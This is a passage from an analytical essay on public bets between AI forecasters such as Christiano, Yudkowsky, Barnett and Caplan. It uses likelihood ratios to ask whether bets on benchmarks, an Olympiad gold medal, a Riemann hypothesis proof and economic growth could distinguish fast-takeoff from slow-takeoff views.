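After Barnett's retrospective, a reader wondered why so few people had accepted such favourable terms. Dozens or perhaps hundreds of LessWrong members with short timelines had seen the offer, the reader wrote, and the low number of takers might be evidence about "actual beliefs vs talked about beliefs". Barnett answered that few people had realised how weak some of the benchmarks were, because it was hard to tell without studying the details, and that he hadn't studied them either.

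Barnett's explanation fits most of those readers better. The terms look generous now because we know how the benchmarks turned out, but a reader in April 2022 would have had to do some work to find that out. Suppose the work took five hours and the reader valued their time at $40 an hour. Even if they reached a credence of 0.85, their expected gain from risking $1,500 to win $500 would be $200, just enough to cover their time. For the even-money bet of $500 a side, they would need a credence of 0.70 to cover it. Readers who didn't check might also have assumed that Barnett and Besiroglu had chosen milestones they knew to be difficult, and lowered their own credences.

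The number of takers also understates how many people wanted to bet. One more reader offered to take the 2030 bet, provided it would be void if the major AI companies deliberately slowed down. Another wanted to bet but feared that others had already claimed the $1,000. A third person then offered to take Barnett and Besiroglu's side for almost any sum, at better odds for the opponent. Anyone interested had to get in touch privately, so the discussion doesn't show whether anyone accepted.

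People on the other side of the argument refused to bet too. One reader predicted that of the seven milestones, only the $1 billion training run was likely by 2030, an outcome that would have won the bet for Barnett and Besiroglu. Another reader offered this person the same 3 to 1 odds that Barnett had received. At those odds, someone 60% confident in the prediction would have expected to make $700 by risking $500 to win $1,500. The first reader declined, saying only that they weren't interested in betting money.

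After discovering that MATH was easy, Barnett turned down a reader's proposal to replace it with a harder test and bet again at the same odds. He said that his mistake the first time had been carelessness, and that he didn't want to spend time looking for a good replacement.

A single refusal is therefore very weak evidence of insincerity. Suppose 5% of people who sincerely held a credence above 0.75 would have asked to bet, compared with 1% of people who only claimed to hold one. Sincere people would refuse 95% of the time and insincere people 99% of the time. Among 100 readers who claimed such a credence, we would expect about five requests if all were sincere and one if none were. In fact, at least four people asked. The percentages are invented, and nobody knows how many such readers there were, but the number of requests doesn't look suspiciously small.

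The reader's suspicion applies more strongly to people who said they were nearly certain. One commenter expected all seven milestones by 2024 and was surprised that anyone would bet otherwise. Someone like this, if 95% confident that at least two would be met, would expect to make $450 from a $500 even-money bet and wouldn't need hours of study to see that the terms were good. The commenter said they didn't bet because others had already taken the offer. The later offer of almost unlimited bets weakens that excuse, although accepting it meant trusting a stranger to pay.

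## Whether benchmark bets can tell fast-takeoff from slow-takeoff views

Even if hundreds of readers had accepted the 2022 offer, their bets would have shown how soon they expected AI to pass certain tests, but hardly anything about which kind of takeoff they expected. A bet can distinguish between two views only if they lead people to give the event different probabilities.

Suppose that people who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a slow one all put 85% on at least two of the seven milestones by 2030. At the odds Helm-Burger took, where the break-even probability is 0.75, everyone in both groups should accept the bet. At 9 to 1, where it is 0.90, everyone should refuse. Unequal stakes can set the break-even probability at any level, but no choice of stakes can separate the two groups, because their credences are the same.

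Unequal stakes help an observer tell two groups apart when their credences differ. If one group puts 90% on an event and the other puts 60% on it, both should back it at even money. If they must risk $3 to win $1, the first group should accept the bet and the second should refuse.

### How much an outcome can show

The result of a bet may also be evidence about which group is right. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is on one view than on the other. A ratio of 2 is one bit of evidence, a ratio of 4 is two bits, and bits from independent events add.

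Suppose the first group gives an event a credence of 0.90 and the second gives it 0.60. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.60, or 1.5, which is 0.58 bits of evidence in favour of the first group. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 0.40/0.10, or 4, which is two bits in favour of the second. The size of the stakes doesn't affect either ratio.

We can calculate before the event how much evidence to expect for the correct view. If the first group is right, the expected evidence is 0.90 × 0.58 − 0.10 × 2, or about 0.33 bits. If the second is right, it is 0.40 × 2 − 0.60 × 0.58, or about 0.45 bits. Someone who starts out thinking the two views are equally probable needs about 4.3 bits to think one is 20 times as probable as the other.

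| Credences of the two groups | Bits if the event happens | Bits if it doesn't | Independent bets needed, on average, for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 and 0.85 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 37 |
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.58 | 2 | 10 to 13 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

### Barnett's neutral markers

In the comments on Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, Barnett explained why he had thought benchmarks were neutral between takeoff views. He expected believers in a fast takeoff to agree that AI would do well on benchmarks before AGI arrived, even if they thought it would have almost no economic effect until then. This neutrality was useful because he wanted people on both sides of the takeoff debate to be able to bet against him. It also meant that the bets tested when AI would improve, not what would happen to the economy afterwards.

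Imagine four forecasters who consider Helm-Burger's side of the 2030 bet.

| Forecaster | Expects powerful AI | Expects takeoff to be | Credence in two milestones by 2030 | Accepts at 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | Soon | Fast | 0.90 | Yes |
| Hugo | Soon | Slow | 0.90 | Yes |
| Ingrid | Late | Fast | 0.50 | No |
| Yusuf | Late | Slow | 0.50 | No |

Farah and Hugo take one side of the bet and Ingrid and Yusuf take the other, but this split gives no information about who expects a fast takeoff.

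In practice, people's views on takeoff speed may be related to when they expect powerful AI. Suppose 60% of the people who expect a fast takeoff also expect AI soon, compared with 40% of those who expect a slow one. The first group is then 1.5 times as likely to accept the bet, so an observer who gave a 50% chance that someone expected a fast takeoff should raise it to 60% if that person accepts. But the observer could have learned just as much by asking when the person expected powerful AI, and an observer who already knew the answer should not change their estimate.

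Barnett's response to losing two bets fits this. His median date for AI to transform human life moved from about 2070 to 2047, yet he said his fundamental model had not changed. He still thought regulation or a war could delay the effects of impressive software for a long time. If fast and slow takeoffs made the milestones equally probable, he had no reason to change his mind about takeoff when he lost.

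One of the seven milestones, a training run costing $1 billion, may have been less neutral between the two views than the rest. Christiano assumed that his probability for it was much higher than Yudkowsky's, because he expected companies to invest enormous sums before AI transformed the world. The two men might have taken opposite sides of a bet on that milestone alone, but the bet would still have mixed their disagreement about investment with any disagreement about dates.

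### The search for a bet in 2021

Christiano and Yudkowsky had spent part of the previous autumn looking for something to bet on. Christiano was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept saying events surprised people like Christiano, and offered to bet on almost any quantity Yudkowsky chose. They found it surprisingly hard to disagree about the next few years. In a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that both men expected AI to look much like other technologies in the near future, and that each then followed what he considered the natural path from there.

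Suppose the best score on a test is 50 and has been rising by 10 points a year. Christiano would predict about 60 next year because he trusts smooth trends. Yudkowsky thinks trends can break at any time, but he has no reason to expect this one to break next year, so he would also predict about 60. In a later discussion with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky predicted that if they tried to negotiate a bet, he would point to a trend that he thought supported him, Christiano would happily bet that it would continue, and Yudkowsky would protest that the trend was his. He thought they might find it easier to bet if they could see only the values for 2010 and 2011, not the graphs.

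Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, suggested combining many small disagreements into one bet. The two men would choose a basket of performance measures and bet on whether more than a certain number would rise above trend within two or three years. To see why this could work, suppose there are 20 measures, and someone who expects smooth progress gives each a 10% chance of rising above trend, while someone who expects jumps gives each 20%.

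1. If a single measure breaks upwards, the likelihood ratio is 2, or one bit.
2. If the measures are independent, the chance that at least four break upwards is 13% on the first view and 59% on the second.
3. If at least four do, the ratio is therefore about 4.4, or 2.1 bits. If fewer do, it is about 2.1 in the other direction, or 1.1 bits.

Reaching 20 to 1 would take five to seven such baskets on average, compared with roughly 70 to 80 bets on single measures. The advantage disappears if all the measures tend to break together, because the basket then amounts to a bet on a single measure.

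Yudkowsky liked the idea in principle but doubted that they could agree on what counted as a break. He also expected benchmark trends in particular to continue, because developers work to raise the scores. He thought the scores might stay on trend while becoming a worse measure of the ability they are supposed to track. So although he is a leading believer in a fast takeoff, he did not expect benchmarks to give much warning of one.

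They came closer to disagreeing over new ideas in AI research. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever innovation in a crowded field helped more than quadrupling the spending on computing. He would count it as significant evidence against his view if DeepMind overtook Google Brain on machine translation in the next year by a margin equivalent to a factor of ten in computing. Yudkowsky expected more advances of that size than Christiano did. Both saw practical difficulties, since a company might never publish the figures and they would have to agree on which fields were crowded. They also considered betting on revenue from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Christiano expected steady yearly growth, but Yudkowsky wouldn't have been surprised if revenue either stagnated for five years or grew massively within two.

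### Events that only one side could win

Economic growth seemed a more natural subject for a bet, but Yudkowsky could have won only as the world was ending. In their first conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard, since he mainly expected growth to stay near its usual rate until AI killed everyone. Their probabilities were far apart, as a useful bet requires, but by the time Yudkowsky won, the money would be worthless and it would already be clear who was right.

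A year without 10% growth would be only slight evidence for Yudkowsky's view. If Christiano had given such growth a 2% chance each year and Yudkowsky had given it no chance, each year without it would provide about 0.03 bits of evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Ten such years would provide 0.29 bits, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

Christiano later suggested terms that would let Yudkowsky win a little sooner. He gave a probability of more than 25% to output growing by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Yudkowsky would win once it became clear there was no time left for four such years, for example if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted that the conditions were somewhat arbitrary and that Yudkowsky would still get nothing until just before the end.

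Yudkowsky also named events that would make him concede a great victory to Christiano, including a $10 trillion training run and salaries of $20 million a year for fairly good programmers. He pointed out that only Christiano could win on these events. When Yudkowsky repeated the list with salaries of $10 million, Christiano replied that he didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, or anyone to spend $10 trillion on training a model until after humanity had faced the main danger from AI. Christiano was predicting neither event, so neither would have made a good bet.

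### The Olympiad forecasts

The two men did disagree about mathematics. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (early 2022), Christiano recorded their forecasts that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025. Christiano gave this 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. At even money, both would have bet against a gold medal. They would have taken opposite sides only at odds between about 5 to 1 and 11.5 to 1 against.

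If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 0.16/0.08, or 2, which is one bit for Yudkowsky. If none did, it would be 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, which is roughly an eighth of a bit for Christiano. The expected evidence is

- 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131 = 0.050 bits if Yudkowsky's probability is right
- 0.92 × 0.131 − 0.08 × 1 = 0.041 bits if Christiano's is right.

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 87 independent bets like this in the first case and 106 in the second.

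Unequal stakes can express the same quantities in money. Suppose each man had $1,000 and logarithmic utility. They would trade tickets that pay $1 if there is a gold medal at 12 cents each, the average of their credences, with Yudkowsky risking $45 and Christiano $333. After a gold medal, Yudkowsky would have $1,333 and Christiano $667, a ratio of 2 in Yudkowsky's favor. Otherwise they would have $955 and $1,045, a ratio of about 1.1 in Christiano's favor. These ratios equal the likelihood ratios, which is why Christiano wrote of bits of "epistemic credit". A reader worked out a similar example in play money.

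After the gold-medal results of July 2025, a Manifold question about the forecast resolved yes with Christiano's confirmation, so Yudkowsky won his one bit. It is less clear what that bit implies about takeoff.

Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his credence in a hard (fast) takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would take it as a sign that engineering effort and social factors limit the pace of AI more than the steady growth of models does. That update requires a likelihood ratio of 2.3. To be consistent with his overall forecast of 8%, he must have given gold a chance of about 13% if a hard takeoff was coming and about 6% if it wasn't. By the same figures, four years without a gold medal should have lowered his credence only from 30% to about 28%.

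He also gave reasons not to read much into the result. He called the forecast mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It involved little trend extrapolation, because there was hardly any trend to go on. It also didn't test whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had invested in proving theorems by machine. Many other questions were relevant to these issues, but he and Yudkowsky hadn't found one they disagreed about.

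Christiano at first suggested that observers who trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight after a gold medal. One reader thought this far too strong and proposed a factor of about 1.05, or 0.07 bits. Christiano agreed that doubling was unreasonable as advice, because each man's forecast reflected a few hours of thought and neither had especially careful views on the subject.

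The readers' forecasts support the lower figure. One gave gold a 30% chance, based on intuition. Another sided with Yudkowsky, probably for different reasons, and thought most people in deep learning would go higher than 16%. A former Olympiad medallist based their argument on the kinds of problem that tend to come up, some of which a specialised program could solve by brute force. People could therefore expect a gold medal without expecting a fast takeoff. When the result came in 2025, one reader said they had lost track of which models of AI had led to the disagreement.

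### The Riemann hypothesis before rapid growth

A bet on which of two events will happen first avoids much of the trouble with dates. If one person expects both events in the 2020s and another expects both in the 2040s, they can still agree or disagree about the order. In 2021 Yudkowsky proposed asking whether a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, before AI greatly increased world economic growth. He thought a machine could prove it long before AI had much effect on the economy.

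Christiano gave a probability of one third to an automated proof coming before sustained world growth of 7% a year. He guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was above 90%. If it was 90%, a proof coming first would favor Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 2.7 (1.4 bits), and rapid growth without a proof would favor Christiano by 6.7 (2.7 bits). Either result would be stronger evidence than the Olympiad forecast.

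Yudkowsky then corrected the guess, saying he was confident that rapid growth would not come before the end of the world but much less confident about the proof. He put the chance of a proof before the end at perhaps 65% if AI took a relatively long time to arrive, and at 40% if it took only about five years, because researchers in a hurry might never get round to the problem. He also worried that growth could reach 7% for reasons unrelated to AI. With his figures in place of 90%, a proof gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 to 2. Yudkowsky might well have refused a bet with a break-even probability of 0.60, roughly midway between one third and 90%.

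Christiano placed formal mathematics somewhere in the middle of the useful things AI might learn to do. He thought 7% growth would come fairly close to the end of that process, leaving plenty of time for a proof first, and he did not find such a proof very surprising. Yudkowsky suspected that the problem might be an unusually easy target for existing methods that were still a long way from AGI, and the two never agreed on a bet.

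The proof came on 20 November 2026. The Hindustan Times (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude produced 17 million lines in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer. It also reports that two independent groups confirmed the result the next day. An opponent could have disputed that the proof was automated, since Alpöge chose the general approach, although he wrote that Claude far outpaced him towards the end.

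World growth had not reached a sustained 7% first. A month earlier, Messer (2026) had observed in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that the AI boom still didn't appear in productivity data. Yudkowsky would therefore have won on the terms Christiano suggested.

Yudkowsky's reaction, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in a review of the news, was about danger, not the order of events. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, reasoning that methods that make AI good at anything testable should also make it good at improving AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says this is possible, but that the ability may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and programming. Yudkowsky raised much the same doubt in 2021.

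The date of the proof was more surprising than the order. As recently as July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected it in the 2040s. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won $200 at even odds. But Farah and Hugo, who both expect powerful AI soon, could both have taken Schwartz's side.

### A third view that predicts the same order

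Another weakness of the ordering test is that some people expect neither kind of takeoff. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) argue that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening but that growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% more reasonable, compared with about 2% now. At 4.7% a year, people would be twice as rich in 15 years.

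They accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. If machines can replace workers, a labour shortage no longer limits production, and even a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth. But they argue that this requires several things to happen together. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy. People have to keep spending most of their money on what machines make, even though they may prefer scarce goods or personal services. Somebody has to buy all the extra output, AI has to speed up research dramatically, and cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain.

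Many people doubt that rapid AI progress would bring rapid economic growth. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 expert forecasters and 401 members of the public. Every group except the AI specialists expected growth of no more than 4% a year, even if AI made rapid progress.

Anyone who holds this third view should have been confident that the proof would come before 7% growth. Suppose an observer thought all three views equally likely in 2021 and gave the proof a 90% chance of coming first on the third view. (Moll and Imas gave no such figure, and 50% for the fast view is a rough average of what Yudkowsky said.)

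| View | Credence before | Chance that the proof comes first | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Fast takeoff | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Rapid progress in AI, modest growth | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

The proof makes a fast takeoff more probable relative to a slow one, but the observer's credence in a fast takeoff falls because the result was most probable under the third view. An observer who considered only Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views would have raised their credence in a fast takeoff from 0.50 to 0.60.

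Measured growth may also be a poor sign of what AI is doing. The economist Philip Trammell explains that statisticians calculate real growth by weighting each good's growth by its share of spending. If AI services grow by 50% a year and make up 4% of spending, they add two percentage points to growth. If they become so cheap that their share falls to 1%, the same 50% growth adds only half a point. Trammell concludes that once robots can build more of themselves, prosperity could explode while measured output does not, or the reverse. A bet on takeoff that is settled by measured output could therefore pay the wrong side.

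### Recent bets on growth

Moll has bet on his opinion, on terms agreed in August 2026 and set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill together risk $60,000 that, by the end of 2033, US output per person, adjusted for inflation, will rise within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. Moll and Andrew Ho risk $240,000 that it won't. The bet breaks even if the probability of such growth is 0.20. If money would be worth only half as much to Albanie and Cohen in such a boom, each would need a credence of at least one third to accept.

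The terms deal with several problems that Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into. Measuring growth from the previous peak excludes a recovery from a recession, which Yudkowsky had worried about in 2021. If growth qualifies in 2030, the losers pay in 2030. The stakes rise with inflation, and only human beings count toward the population when calculating output per person. But nobody deposits any money, so the winners have to rely on the losers' reputations.

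The bet separates people who expect an economic explosion by 2033 from everyone else, which is different from separating fast-takeoff from slow-takeoff views. The document calls MacAskill's side the "fast-growth side", but even Christiano's slow takeoff means growth of about 19% a year, and someone who expected that to begin soon in the United States should join MacAskill. Someone who expected a slow takeoff in the 2050s should side with Moll. So should someone who expected growth to stay ordinary until AI killed everyone, if they bet at all.

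In 2023, a year after betting against rapid progress on benchmarks, Barnett bet that world output would grow by more than 30% in a single year by 2043. He risked $1,000 against $4,000 from Ted Sanders, who also agreed to pay if world energy consumption rose that fast, and $500 against $2,000 from Caplan. The earlier and later bets both fit someone who expects a slow takeoff that ends in explosive growth, with a long delay between good test scores and economic change, though an observer could think he had gone from AI sceptic to enthusiast.

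In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan gives reasons much like those of Moll and Imas. He expects shortages, politics and building permits to hold AI back, no matter how capable it becomes. So this bet, too, was between explosive and ordinary growth.

Caplan and Barnett fixed their stakes as amounts of an American share index bought in July 2023, because $2,000 might be a trivial sum after a boom. This partly solves the problem of money losing its value, but it doesn't help with a bettor who expects to be dead when the bet is settled. If a bettor has logarithmic utility and their wealth rises and falls with the index, each unit of the index is worth the same to them in every outcome, so the break-even probability is 0.20 even if everyone becomes ten times richer.

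### Designing a bet that would separate the views

A benchmark could still be useful in a bet that pairs it with an economic measure. The bettors could ask whether AI will reach some score before world economic growth reaches 7%, rather than whether it will do so by 2030. The score should measure an ability that believers in a slow takeoff expect to appear only after large economic effects. The Riemann hypothesis was a poor choice by this standard, because Christiano thought a proof could easily come before those effects. He named better candidates in 2021. For example, he said it would be a clear sign against his view if AI could run an automated factory that builds more factories but had very little effect on the economy.

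Everyone should write down their probabilities beforehand, including people who hold a third view. Christiano would then not have had to guess that Yudkowsky's figure was above 90%. The next table gives invented probabilities of this kind for the automated factory. "Growth" means sustained world growth of 7% a year.

| What happens | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Rapid progress in AI, modest growth |
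|---|---|---|---|
| Growth comes before the factory | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| The factory comes first, and growth within three years | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| The factory comes first, and no such growth for three years | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| AI kills everyone before the result is known | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

Growth before the factory would favour a slow takeoff over a fast one by 14 to 1, or 3.8 bits. Three years without growth after the factory would favour the third view over a slow takeoff by 16 to 1. But in every row where bettors survive to collect, believers in a fast takeoff gave the result a lower probability than holders of at least one other view, so they could beat one of the other two sides but never both.

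One remedy is to add bets on events that fast-takeoff believers think are more likely than slow-takeoff believers do, and that would happen while money still mattered. The best candidate from Christiano and Yudkowsky's conversations is the tenfold saving in computing. If Yudkowsky gave it a 40% chance within two years and Christiano gave it 10%, the saving would provide two bits of evidence for Yudkowsky's view if it happened and 0.6 bits for Christiano's if it didn't. Either man could collect his winnings in time to spend them. They would need to specify the task, the rival system and the source of the figures in advance, since both expected to argue about these.

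The other remedy is for the sceptics to pay first, as Caplan did, but only when the factory appears. A believer who expects disaster soon afterwards would receive $100 that day and repay $200, adjusted for inflation, three years later if anyone was still alive. At a real interest rate of 5%, the believer's break-even probability of disaster would be 0.42, compared with 0.06 for Yudkowsky's 13-year bet. Disagreements about when powerful AI will arrive would also stay out of the bet, because nobody owes anything if the factory never appears.
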